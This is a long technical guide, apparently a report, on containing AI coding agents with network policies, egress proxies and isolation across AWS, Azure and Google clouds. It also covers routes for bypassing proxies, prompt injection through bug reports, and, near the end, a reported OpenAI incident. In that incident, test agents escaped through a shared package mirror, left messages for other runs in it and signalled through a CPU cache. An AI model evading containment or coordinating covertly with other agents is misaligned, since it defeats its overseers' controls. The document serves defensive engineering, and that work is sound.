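A domain-name policy, or FQDN policy (for fully qualified domain name), lets the platform team write the host name instead. The network still works with numbers, so the software has to translate. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* describes the steps:

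1. The pod asks for the address of a host name, and a proxy checks the name against the policy.
2. If the policy permits the name, the query goes to the cluster's name server and from there to Amazon's.
3. The answer contains one or more numeric addresses and a time limit for using them.
4. The software writes those addresses into a table in the machine's kernel.
5. When the pod opens a connection, the kernel checks the destination against the table.

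Most weaknesses of domain-name policies arise because the kernel checks IP addresses rather than names. Cilium's documentation therefore warns that name-based rules have all the limitations of IP-based rules. Many sites share an address because they use the same load balancer or content delivery network. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* states that allowing a pod to contact one domain at a shared address also lets it contact every other domain there.

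Google's version also rejects new connections to an address after its time limit has passed, so a program that looks up a name once and remembers the answer may stop working later. Long-lived connections survive even when an administrator deletes the policy, so a team that wants to cut off a misbehaving agent must also stop its pod.

### One rule on three clouds

Podala Narasimha gives a rule short enough to compare across providers. The agent's pod may contact only the cluster's name server, one tool gateway and one model endpoint. A tool gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that authenticates the agent and checks each call. For the coding agent, the code host, package mirror and issue tracker would be behind it. The pod cannot access the Kubernetes control interface, and a separate sandbox for generated code would typically get no outside access. The rule does not cover what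 the gateway and the services behind it can contact.

Podala Narasimha's main example uses Cilium. It identifies the gateway by its Kubernetes labels and the model endpoint by its domain name, and it allows DNS lookups of any name. Each cloud provider's native version works differently, and the providers' documentation differs in places from Podala Narasimha's summary of it.

**Amazon EKS.** EKS supports name-based rules only on machines that EKS Auto Mode starts. Auto Mode is an option in which AWS manages the machines as well as the cluster. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced the rules in December 2025, first for new clusters. On Auto Mode machines, one policy can hold the whole rule, and the DNS proxy refuses lookups of names that aren't in the policy. Podala Narasimha writes that EKS has no name-based rules, so a company needs Cilium or a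 compulsory egress proxy, but this is out of date for Auto Mode clusters.

In a cluster with Auto Mode machines and others, the name-based part of the policy covers only the Auto Mode ones, so the platform team has to make sure that Kubernetes never places an agent on the others. The team also has to give the name-based policy a different name from any standard policy in the same namespace, because EKS accepts duplicate names without an error but may enforce neither policy correctly. Podala Narasimha's alternative is also restricted on machines in the company's own data centre, because AWS's *Configure Kubernetes Network Policies for hybrid nodes* excludes Cilium's own policy types from support.

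For this rule, a company without Auto Mode can instead set up a private link to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, which gives the endpoint a private address inside the company's network. That address changes far less often than a public one, so the company can name it in a standard policy. The company should also limit the link's own access policy to the agents' identity and the model calls they need.

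**Azure AKS** supports the rule through Cilium policies, but it requires Microsoft's Cilium-based networking and a paid add-on, Advanced Container Networking Services. Microsoft doesn't support a wildcard for all names in the DNS part of a policy, so Podala Narasimha's Cilium example won't work there unchanged. The team has to list the names that the agent may look up. This takes a little more effort, but the rule is stricter because it closes the lookup channel that the original example leaves open.

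As of August 2026, Microsoft still warned that pods under these policies may slow down when they handle more than 1,000 requests per second. A single coding agent won't come close to that rate because it mostly waits for the model. The gateway might reach it, which would matter if the company also puts a name-based policy on the gateway's pods. If each agent makes one tool call per second, about a thousand agents would bring a gateway pod to 1,000 requests per second.

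Other restrictions may affect a company sooner. The feature doesn't work with node-local DNS, a common way to speed up lookups by caching them on each machine. Microsoft notes that containers built on Alpine, a small Linux system, may have trouble resolving names. It also says AKS will "block" name-based policies if somebody disables the add-on's security features, but doesn't specify whether the agent then loses its access or its restrictions. This is worth testing before the company depends on the feature.

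**Google GKE.** GKE needs two policies for the same rule. Google's name-based policy covers the model endpoint but can't name a service inside the cluster, so a standard policy has to permit the gateway and the name server. The pod can make any connection that either policy permits. The cluster must use Google's Dataplane V2 networking and one of two name servers that Google supports. It also can't use Cloud Service Mesh, Google's system for encrypted traffic between services. Podala Narasimha recommends encrypting traffic between agents, gateway and tools, so on GKE the company would need another way to do that.

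Google limits each policy to 50 IP addresses. Podala Narasimha reports this as a limit for each host name, but Google's documentation applies it to the whole policy and sets a separate limit of 100 for each name. One model endpoint should fit easily, but a longer allowlist with several large sites might exceed the policy limit. Google doesn't describe what happens to the addresses above that limit, so a team that exceeds it should expect some connections to fail unpredictably.

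More seriously, the rule on GKE permits more than it appears to. Google allows all name lookups, whatever the policy. Its cloud services also share a range of addresses, so permission to contact one covers the others. Google gives the example of its virtual machine service. If the model endpoint belongs to the same range, as its name suggests, then a policy that lists only that endpoint also lets the agent send packets to Google's file storage. Google's services still require credentials, but an attacker can supply those. Podala Narasimha recommends VPC Service Controls, which limits where data in Google's services can go even when the credentials are valid. For agents on GKE, that looks like a necessary part of the rule.

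| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native rule for the model endpoint's name | Yes, on Auto Mode machines only | Yes, with a paid add-on | Yes, with Dataplane V2 |
| Rule for the gateway | In the same policy | In the same policy | In a separate policy |
| Names the agent can look up | Only permitted ones | Only permitted ones | All |
| Documented limit | No name-based rules on other machines | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per policy |

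Several smaller differences make it risky to copy rules between clouds. On GKE, a wildcard for a company's domain covers only one level of subdomain, so it matches `api.company.com` but not `eu.api.company.com`. On EKS, a lookup that the pod's policy permits can still fail if the company's central DNS filter blocks the name, and a developer who checks only the policy won't find the cause. A company that runs agents on all three clouds should therefore keep one description of what an agent may contact, write each cloud's rules separately, and test them by trying to reach destinations they should block.

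### Account, cluster or namespace

These rules are easier to maintain if the agents' part of the network starts with few routes. Companies commonly separate it in one of three ways: an account for each agent fleet (all the agents that one team or product runs), a separate cluster in an existing account, or a namespace in a cluster shared with other workloads.

A separate cloud account (a subscription in Microsoft's cloud or a project in Google's) comes closest to the isolated lab. A virtual network that the platform team creates there has no route to the company's other networks until somebody adds one. If an engineer attaches it to the transit hub so that the coding agent can reach the internal code host, that can bring back all the routes the company wanted to avoid. A private link to the tool gateway alone is safer because it connects the agents to one service rather than a whole network.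 With this layout, each fleet needs another cluster, another set of logs and more network links, and somebody has to keep them all up to date. Templates make later accounts much easier to set up than the first.

A separate cluster gives the agents their own machines, name server and Kubernetes control interface, so a mistake in another team's network policy can no longer affect them. But AWS's *Navigating enterprise networking challenges with Amazon EKS Auto Mode* explains that EKS pods receive addresses from the surrounding virtual network. If that network is peered with others, the agents have the same routes as everything else in it, even in a separate cluster. Giving the agents subnets with their own route table solves this. Auto Mode can place pods in different subnets from the machines they run on, and AWS also lets administrators set a group of machines to deny traffic by default.

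A namespace costs the least and can be ready in an afternoon, but only network policies separate the agent from other workloads' services. The default-deny policy should select every pod in the namespace. If it selects only pods with an "agent" label, a pod started without the label is unrestricted. The agents' developers shouldn't be able to edit these policies, which should be backed up by a cluster-wide "deny" rule. All three providers offer some form of cluster-wide rule, although on GKE an administrator has to enable it first, according to Google Cloud's *Control cluster-wide communication using network policies*.

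| | Still shared with other workloads | Effort | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account per fleet | Only what the company connects on purpose | High for the first, lower with templates | Highest: cluster, logs and links for each fleet |
| Separate cluster | Virtual network and its routes, unless the agents have their own subnets | Moderate | A second cluster and its idle capacity |
| Namespace | Cluster, name server, network software and often machines | Low at first, with constant policy upkeep | Lowest |

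The coding agent reads bug reports from strangers, which justifies a separate account once it is more than a pilot. A few agents that work only on text from employees can reasonably start in a namespace on dedicated machines. With any of the layouts, separating the agents in one fleet from each other still takes a network policy inside the cluster.

### How long the work takes

The general approach, microsegmentation, divides a network into small segments so that each workload can contact only what it needs. It is part of zero trust, the principle that a connection should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The standard US reference is *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the standards body NIST in 2020 as SP 800-207. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* still lists it among the foundational documents. In a passage quoted by CISA, NIST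 expects organisations to introduce zero trust in steps and to protect their most valuable data.

CISA divides the work into four phases: choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, write the policy, and deploy it. An organisation repeats all four for each application or environment. CISA suggests first running a new policy in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, to reveal missed dependencies. In one of its three examples, based on its work with government agencies, an organisation with mostly on-premises systems first separated large areas, such as the data centre, from users' devices, then moved on to smaller segments, starting with those that were easy to change. For each smaller segment, it refined the policy in permissive mode and tested it with a pilot group.

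CISA does not say how long any of this takes, and independent measurements are hard to find, but the dates of the government's own programme give some indication. A White House memorandum of January 2022 required civilian agencies to adopt zero trust and isolate their environments from each other. Three and a half years later, CISA published its guide as "Part One: Introduction and Planning", with the technical guide still to follow. Publication dates are a poor measure of how fast agencies work, but a company that expects to segment its whole network in a few months is probably too optimistic.

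The company can contain agents before it finishes that project. CISA's second example is an organisation that moved to the cloud and built segmentation into each new environment from the start, and CISA recommends doing the same with new applications. An agent fleet is a new application with few established dependencies, no long-standing users, and a rule with three destinations, so the company can build a segment for it now and leave the payroll system where it is.

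CISA suggests watching an existing application's traffic to draw up a first list of its dependencies, a phase that agents make harder. Watching traffic works reasonably well for a billing system, which contacts the same services every day. The coding agent's needs change with the bugs it is fixing, so a list drawn up from a month in permissive mode won't include everything it needs the next month. Sending all tool traffic through the gateway keeps the network rule short, but the company still has to decide which requests the gateway should permit.

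Old systems need their own protection in addition to the controls on the agents' network. CISA notes that segmentation software often can't run on legacy machines, so network devices have to restrict the traffic to and from them. For the old database server, a firewall directly in front of it could accept connections only from the tool gateway and the few applications that already use the database. The server would then have some protection even if somebody later connected the agents' network to the transit hub by mistake.

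## How an egress proxy filters agent traffic and where it fails

Network rules control which machines the coding agent can exchange packets with, but they can't distinguish a request to the issue tracker that reads a bug report from one that deletes it. An egress proxy can distinguish them if all of the agent's traffic goes through it and it can read the requests. In a company, meeting those two conditions takes more work than installing the proxy.

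### One request, step by step

Most of the coding agent's traffic uses HTTPS, which puts an ordinary web request inside a layer of encryption, TLS. AWS's *Securing Egress Architectures with Network Firewall Proxy* (2025) explains how AWS's own proxy handles such traffic. If the agent fetches a bug report and the proxy doesn't decrypt anything, the steps are roughly these:

1. The agent's program connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT message, which names the issue tracker's host.
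2. The proxy checks that name against its rules. If they permit it, the proxy looks up the numeric address itself and connects to it.
3. Through that connection, the program starts a TLS handshake with the issue tracker. Its first message normally repeats the host name in readable form, in a field for the Server Name Indication (SNI), because a server that hosts many sites has to know which one the program wants.
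4. The issue tracker replies with a certificate, and the program checks that an authority it trusts has signed it.
5. The program sends the request proper. Encryption now hides the method (GET reads, POST creates, DELETE removes), the path that identifies the bug report, and any text or credentials.

With decryption switched on, the handshake ends at the proxy instead. The proxy makes a certificate in the issue tracker's name, signs it with the company's certificate authority, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real issue tracker. It can then read each request before forwarding it and each response before returning it. The program accepts the proxy's certificate only if someone has configured it to trust the company's authority.

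### Forced and voluntary proxies

The usual way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to put the proxy's address in environment variables, settings that programs read when they start. Most download tools, package managers and model providers' libraries use these variables, but a program can ignore them. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, shows that a few lines of ordinary Python can open a connection without the proxy. An agent might bypass the proxy unintentionally by picking a library that doesn't read the variables.

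A proxy can therefore enforce its rules only if the network gives the sandbox no other way out. simedw's account starts with Docker's internal networks, which have no route to the outside, and a proxy connected to both the internal network and an external one. The sandbox could still reach Docker's name server, services on the host and other containers on the same network. It could also use IPv6 unless somebody handled that separately.

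In V7's production set-up, each run gets its own virtual network, with firewall rules that allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The sandbox has no DNS because the proxy looks up all names. The firewall rules also cap connections and bandwidth so that one runaway agent can't fill the shared link. The environment variables remain only to help tools find the proxy.

AWS's proxy shows how much depends on the network around it. Workloads have to be configured to use it, and it attaches to a NAT gateway, the component through which private machines normally reach the internet. AWS warns that the proxy's policies don't apply to traffic that a company simply routes to that gateway. If the platform team installs the proxy and leaves the agents' subnet with its old route, the subnet has two exits and only one has a filter. The subnet doesn't need an internet route to use the proxy, so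 the team should remove it. (The proxy is also young. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall* described it in August 2026 as a public preview in one region.)

The network redirects traffic into a transparent proxy whether or not the program is set up to use one, but the proxy may cover only some of the traffic. The set-up in Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy* redirects the two standard web ports, 80 and 443, and forwards everything else normally. Cloudflare's sandboxes also intercept only those two ports. To close the others, a company has to switch off general internet access, and even then DNS remains available through Cloudflare's servers.

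OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, removes an agent's direct network access where it can. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a Docker sandbox has networking disabled and a virtual machine has no network device, so outbound requests travel over a private channel to a supervisor outside. On Kubernetes, OpenShell relies on a network policy to block direct connections, but some EKS machines don't enforce such policies. A quick way to test any of these products is to clear the proxy variables inside a sandbox and try to contact an outside host directly.

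Because the proxy does the name lookups, it can also reject a name based on the address it resolves to. V7's proxy rejects any name that resolves to a private address, so that an allowed name can't lead to the cloud's metadata service. A company would have to adapt that rule because its own package mirror and code host probably have private addresses. NVIDIA makes an exception for hosts that the policy names exactly, but always blocks the metadata address.

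A shared proxy must also identify which agent is making each request. V7 gives each run a short-lived token that identifies the customer the run serves and lists the domains and models it may use. The agent can read the token, which soon expires. Without a similar identifier, the proxy can distinguish agents only by network address, and AWS notes that its proxy loses even those addresses when it sits behind certain other AWS services.

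### What each level of inspection can see

A DNS filter controls whether a program can look up a host's address. AWS's DNS Firewall can also return a custom answer for a blocked name, according to *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic*. The filter adds little delay because it acts on a lookup that the program needs anyway, and its logs show which services the company uses but not the content of the traffic. It can't monitor what happens after the lookup or stop a program from connecting if it already has the IP address.

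A filter that reads the Server Name Indication (SNI) in the TLS handshake can allow or drop each connection by host name without decrypting it. This takes little computing and exposes no more private information than DNS lookup logs do. However, the filter can't see the request's method, path or content, or verify that the encrypted request is for the host named in the SNI.

The program that opens a connection also chooses the name in the SNI. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* states that the firewall filters connections by this name, not by IP address. A program could therefore give a permitted name and connect to another server. In October 2026, AWS added an optional check that its own name server returned the connection's destination address for a permitted domain. Used alone in an allowlist, this check permits matching traffic but doesn't block the rest,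 so a company has to combine it with the SNI check.

By default, the domain lists in a central AWS firewall cover only traffic from the firewall's own network. If the agents' traffic arrives from another network through the transit hub, the domain rules do not apply to it until an administrator adds that network's address range. Since June 2026, the firewall has been able to track containers' addresses as they change, which makes it easier to write rules for agents in a shared cluster.

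**Decryption.** A proxy that decrypts traffic can allow or block a request based on its method, path and even wording, and can replace the agent's placeholder key with a real one. simedw points out that without decryption, permission to contact a model provider covers every model, operation and credential, including, presumably, an attacker's own key.

TLS inspection adds delay mainly at the start of each connection, when two handshakes replace one. AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations in Amazon Network Firewall* says there will be some initial delay, and more if the firewall checks whether certificates have been revoked, but gives no figures and tells customers to run their own tests. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls its proxy's delay "extremely minimal", also without a measurement. The delay is probably negligible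 compared with the time a model call takes, but it might slow a package installation that opens hundreds of short connections.

The proxy also needs computing power to decrypt and re-encrypt every byte. AWS charges for the amount of traffic inspected and the number of firewall endpoints. Inspecting traffic from an agent that repeatedly downloads large packages could become expensive, which is one reason to install the packages in the image.

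The biggest drawback of a decrypting proxy is the loss of privacy, because it exposes source code, prompts, customers' bug reports and live credentials. Gupta, in *Egress Control for AI Agents*, advises against logging full request bodies by default, because the log would contain a copy of all the sensitive data the agent has handled, probably with weaker access controls than the original. He would record the destination, the decision, the matching rule, and the body's size and hash (a short fingerprint), and keep whole bodies only for blocked requests or deliberate investigations. Gupta argues that privacy is easier to handle for agents than for employees' browsing. This is true for a build runner, but on a developer's laptop the company has to make sure that the proxy decrypts the agent's traffic and not the developer's.

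Whoever holds a certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust that authority. AWS's design signs certificates with an authority that can be subordinate to the company's main one. Cloudflare (2026) and NVIDIA instead create a short-lived authority for each sandbox, and Cloudflare says the private key never leaves the process that runs beside the sandbox. This is the better choice for agents because a stolen key puts only one sandbox at risk.

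### What breaks

**Certificates.** Programs keep their lists of trusted certificate authorities in different places, so adding the company's authority to the operating system often isn't enough. V7 sets five variables to cover Python, Node, curl and other tools. NVIDIA sets six, and Cloudflare describes its automatic set-up as a best effort. AWS's *Troubleshooting TLS inspection* explains that some AWS clients use their own internal list and need another variable, so even AWS's software can fail behind AWS's firewall.

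When a program rejects the proxy's certificate, the quickest fix is to switch off certificate checks, and simedw warns that agents are good at finding it. The request still goes through the proxy, but the agent may leave the checks disabled in the code it writes. The coding agent could then repair a customer's bug and ship a program that no longer verifies which server it is talking to.

Some programs pin a certificate, meaning they accept only the one their developer chose, so changing trust settings doesn't make them accept the proxy's. Connections also fail when a service requires the program to present its own certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the program's private key. A company can exempt these hosts from decryption, as OpenShell allows, but it then can't enforce rules on methods and paths for them. If only one old tool needs the exemption, replacing it may be easier.

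**A second inspecting proxy.** Many companies already decrypt their employees' web traffic, so a sandbox on a laptop may sit behind both the agent's proxy and a corporate one. The agent's proxy then receives certificates signed by the corporate proxy, and rejects them unless the corporate certificate authority is on its own trust list. Adding that authority only inside the sandbox doesn't fix this, because programs there see the agent's proxy's certificates. Those programs do need the corporate authority for hosts that the agent's proxy exempts from decryption, so installing it in both places from the start is easiest. A program that pins certificates also needs an exemption in both proxies, which different teams probably run.

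**Non-web protocols.** AWS's proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so AWS suggests sending other traffic through an ordinary firewall. The coding agent would hit this limit if it tried to fetch the repository over SSH, which many developers use for code hosts. Switching the repository's address to HTTPS solves that. Database connections are harder to filter. AWS can't decrypt protocols that begin in plain text and switch to encryption partway, as some mail and database connections do. OpenShell can relay database traffic to a listed host, but it applies no rules to what the agent does there.

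Model providers often stream a reply in small pieces over one long connection. simedw found that if the provider's side failed midway, the proxy closed the connection and the model library kept waiting for the next piece. V7 now adds an error message to the stream before closing it. Connections also died silently, and by default Linux takes about two hours to detect this. V7 cut that to about 14 seconds by having the proxy test idle connections.

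AWS's decrypting firewall has an idle limit of about 120 seconds, so a model that reasons for longer without sending anything could lose its connection. The firewall also drops WebSockets, a type of two-way connection, when they run over HTTP/2 but not the older HTTP/1.1.

Open streams also outlast a change of policy in OpenShell, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, just as open connections do on GKE.

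Encrypted Client Hello, an extension of TLS, hides the server name. AWS's decrypting firewall resets connections in which it finds no server name, and AWS suggests excluding workloads that need the extension from inspection. A proxy that programs contact with CONNECT has less trouble, because the program must still give the proxy its destination.

QUIC, a newer transport for web traffic, doesn't use the TCP connections that most inspecting proxies rely on, and AWS can't decrypt it. Blocking QUIC usually works because web clients fall back to TCP. HTTP/2 causes a less visible failure. Since March 2026, AWS's documentation has warned that HTTP rules on decrypted traffic don't protect against HTTP/2 requests, which need their own rules. If a company blocks a dangerous request only in the HTTP rules, the same request may succeed over HTTP/2.

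Turning on decryption can disrupt traffic through a shared firewall. AWS says its firewall drops existing connections that fall within the new inspection scope. If that scope covers the whole company, the billing system loses its connections along with the agents. The platform team should limit the scope to the agents' subnets, which also keeps the certificate problems from affecting other workloads.

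One of simedw's problems was unrelated to encryption. Claude Code requests settings from two addresses at start-up, and it hung when the proxy allowed the requests but the replies were unexpected. V7's proxy now immediately answers these requests with "not found". An administrator could take a long time to find this cause if the log shows only permitted traffic.

### Permitting a domain or permitting an action

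Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry permits every function at that address. A code host serves the company's repository and everyone else's under the same domain name, so an agent allowed to reach one can reach the others. An instruction hidden in a bug report could cause the coding agent to copy source code into a stranger's repository, and a domain filter would allow the connection because the host is on the allowlist.

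Cloud providers' own domains are broader still. *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a guide written by AWS engineers and republished by HKU SPACE, includes `.amazonaws.com` in its sample allowlist. It warns that this entry also permits public storage buckets and other services that any AWS customer can set up, and recommends private links for AWS services instead. It also notes that pages on AWS's documentation site load parts from `cloudfront.net`, a delivery network that many unrelated customers share. Adding that domain to fix one broken page could let an agent reach content from all of those customers.

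Rules on methods and paths can separate these cases. NVIDIA gives a sample policy for GitHub that lets the agent read anything its credential can read, write freely to one repository, and only create or edit issues in another. The products differ in how much of this they offer:

| | Domain | Method and path | Calling program | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS domain lists | Yes | No | No | List of names |
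| AWS proxy (preview) | Yes | Yes, with decryption | No | Rules in order of priority |
| Cloudflare outbound handlers | Yes | Yes | No, but rules can differ by sandbox | JavaScript or TypeScript code |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy file |

Writing rules on HTTP methods requires some knowledge of how the service uses them. Cloudflare's introductory example is a handler that refuses everything except GET. That handler would stop a coding agent from downloading its repository, because git, the standard tool for fetching and sending code, uses POST for both over HTTPS. An example rule in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* permits POST only to the path git uses for fetching. Rules for npm, the JavaScript package manager, also need service-specific detail, because some package names contain an encoded slash that OpenShell rejects unless the policy allows it.

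GitHub and many other services also offer a GraphQL interface, in which reading and deleting can both be POST requests to the same path. The proxy has to read the request body to tell them apart. OpenShell does this, and it refuses a batch of operations if any one of them isn't permitted. It also refuses requests that refer to a stored operation only by a code, unless the company has registered what that code means.

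OpenShell can also restrict each destination to particular programs. For example, a company could let the package manager contact the package registry but block a script the agent has just written from doing so. OpenShell records a fingerprint of a program's file when the program first connects, and refuses access if the file later changes. The protection depends on naming narrow tools, because a permission for Python covers every Python script. Programs can also inherit permission from a parent process, so a policy that names the agent's main program may allow everything that program starts.

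These finer rules are easy to leave inactive. As of November 2026, an OpenShell entry without a protocol setting permits any method and path at the host, so it works as a domain rule. With the setting, OpenShell by default logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them until the company switches to enforcement. This default is the same idea as CISA's permissive mode, and NVIDIA recommends making the switch after testing the rules.

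Cloudflare's handlers are the most flexible of the four because they are ordinary code. They can apply one set of rules while the agent installs its packages and a stricter set afterwards. Cloudflare reasonably presents this as an advantage over fixed lists of domains, but a bug in the code is also a flaw in the containment. A security team therefore has to review and test the code, which takes longer than checking a list of names.

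Even a correct action rule doesn't restrict the text an agent sends within a permitted action. The coding agent has to post comments on the issue tracker, and a comment can contain a password. Gupta suggests scanning request bodies for credentials, for long encoded strings where there should be a sentence, and for sudden changes in size, such as 200 kilobytes from a tool that normally sends 200 characters. These scans should catch careless leaks but are unlikely to catch an agent that describes confidential code in plain English.

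The company needs its most detailed rules only for some hosts. The proxy should filter individual actions on the code host and the issue tracker, because outsiders can write there and the agent holds credentials for both. Access to the package registry should at least be read-only, since anyone with an account can publish to it. Filtering by hostname is good enough for a host that serves only one organisation's own files and accepts no uploads, but few hosts that developers use are like this.

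### Traffic from tool servers

Agents often reach other systems through tool servers, separate programs that each offer a set of actions, such as searching the issue tracker. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the coding agent uses one to look up a bug report, the server makes the outside connection. If the server runs in a different container or on a different machine, that connection doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy. The lab has the same gap when a search tool runs outside the sandbox, alongside Inspect.

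An agent that follows a malicious instruction can still choose which tool to call and what to send it. Gupta therefore recommends putting every tool server behind the same default-deny proxy, with a separate and shorter allowlist. A server that wraps the issue tracker, for example, should be able to contact only the issue tracker. This is a practitioner's advice without measurements, but it follows from the fact that tool servers open their own outbound connections. The separate allowlist also needs little upkeep, because the destinations a tool server has to reach change far less often than the agent's.

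The proxy's rules on methods and paths don't help much between the agent and the tool server. MCP calls over the web normally arrive as POST requests to a single address, with the name of the tool in the body, so a request to read a bug report has the same method and path as a request to delete it. A local tool server might not use the network to talk to the agent. The tool gateway or the server itself has to check individual tool calls.

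Some suppliers run the tool server on their own machines, where the company can't impose a proxy. The company then controls only what the agent sends to the supplier and which credentials the supplier holds. For the coding agent, it would be safer to run the issue tracker's tool server in-house, with its own entry in the proxy, even if the supplier offers a hosted version that is quick to connect.

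## Shared internal services as indirect routes to the internet

Tool servers and most of the internal services on an agent's allowlist open their own outbound connections. A package mirror downloads from public registries, an issue tracker sends notifications, and a model gateway (an internal server that relays requests to a model provider) contacts the provider. None of this traffic passes through the agent's egress proxy. If an agent can make one of these services act for it, it can reach hosts that are not on its allowlist.

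### Drawing the allowlist as a graph

A workload's indirect reach is what it could contact through the services it is allowed to contact. A platform team can find it by drawing a graph in which each workload, service and outside destination is a point, and an arrow from A to B means the network lets A open a connection to B.

The team starts with the agent's allowlist, adds every destination that the services already in the set may contact, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is everything the agent could reach in the worst case, where it has taken control of every service along the way. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes the same idea: if a workload can take over an allowed destination, it can also reach whatever that destination can reach.

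Suppose the coding agent may contact four internal services, and the services they contact have no outbound connections of their own.

| Service on the agent's allowlist | What that service may contact | After the company restricts the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | Identity provider, artifact store | No change |
| Package mirror | Any address on the internet | Two public registries |
| Model gateway | Model provider, log store | No change |
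| Issue tracker | Identity provider, chat server | No change |

The identity provider checks who users and programs are, and the artifact store holds the finished output of builds. The agent's allowlist has only four entries, but the agent can indirectly reach the whole internet because the mirror can contact any address. If a firewall limits the mirror to the two registries it copies from, the agent's indirect reach shrinks to eleven named destinations, with no change to the agent's own rules. These are the four services on the allowlist, five more that they contact, and the two registries. Only the registries and the model provider are outside the company.

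Closing one route to the internet doesn't contain an agent if another stays open. If the agent can use a code host that starts jobs on build runners with ordinary internet access, it can still reach the whole internet through those runners. The team therefore has to trace every connection between services, including those that start at services nobody associates with agents.

The worst case overstates the risk because it treats a well-maintained identity provider as being as easy to take over as a forgotten wiki. The graph can also miss routes, because an agent can affect systems it can't contact, such as a build runner that later picks up a file the agent wrote. The graph therefore also needs arrows to every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by a security company whose researchers presented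 seven sandbox escapes in coding tools, argues that the boundary has to include all of these systems.

### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

The best-documented example is the environment in which OpenAI trained and tested its models. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others could browse or install packages within limits.

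The containers used internal mirrors instead of contacting public package registries. One mirror was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The mirrors reduced direct contact with outside systems and made installation more reliable. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. For workloads that needed web pages, OpenAI could add a centrally controlled web cache.

In July 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems through a shared internal package proxy, including production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described the agents' network access as limited to installing packages through this proxy and its cache, so their allowlist was about as short as a useful one can be. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the proxy itself had internet access so that it could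 download packages.

Stronger sandboxes alone would not have changed that route. The OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor in a public talk on agent sandboxes on 1 July, according to The Stack. A microVM protects the host, but it doesn't affect which services the code may contact or where those services connect. OpenAI's technical report concludes that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when workloads can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that lead outside.

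The conditions were unusual because the models were very good at finding software flaws, ran with reduced safeguards, and worked on some tasks that may have been impossible. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. The figure is OpenAI's own, but an ordinary coding agent would plausibly be far less likely to attack a mirror. The network structure is common, though, and GitLab points out that build runners, hosted sandboxes and tool servers share it. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

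### Storage that connects separate runs

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but the mirror connected them because they could write to it as well as download from it. On 12 May 2026, an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't get left a note in Artifactory asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. Agents running different models on different evaluations could use it, as SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports from a talk by two OpenAI employees. The shared credential gave the agents enough access to set up this first board without exploiting a software flaw.

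The notes outlasted the runs because they were stored in a service that every later run also used, so agents could build on what earlier ones had learnt. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, which cleared the board. It also removed the shared credential, but a new board appeared within days. Giving each agent a separate identity would show which agent wrote each note, but it wouldn't isolate the runs if they could all still leave data in the same place.

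For a company, the more likely danger is prompt injection. If the coding agent copies a malicious instruction from a bug report into shared storage, an agent working for another team may read it and have no reason to suspect a stranger wrote it. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

Companies also have shared storage, such as build caches, test databases and unmaintained network folders. The safest arrangement is to give each run its own writable area, which the platform deletes afterwards, and make all shared storage read-only. If a result has to outlast the run, the harness can collect it from outside the sandbox and check it before other workloads use it.

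Runs that share a machine aren't completely isolated, even with separate storage. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in a later OpenAI security test communicated through a processor's cache. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) adds that the agents were in separate virtual machines and that they were given hints about how to do it in most of the tests. For most companies, shared folders are a much higher priority than shared processors.

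### How OpenAI redesigned the environment

On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from workloads on its container platform and required all of them to run in microVMs. The requirement suggests that some had been running without one, despite the approach Bhardwaj had described three weeks earlier. OpenAI also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from the platform. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, which disrupted its research considerably.

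The longer-term design in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control any single workload, service or machine. It requires high-risk or untrusted code from a model to run in a virtual machine sandbox, and extends stronger isolation to software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output. In a company, that software might include the program that unpacks files a coding agent attaches to an issue.

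Two layers of network controls surround these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure, so a mistake in one layer doesn't open a route by itself. A company that copies this design should make sure the layers are independent. A second layer gives little extra protection if the same administrator account can change both or the same software enforces them.

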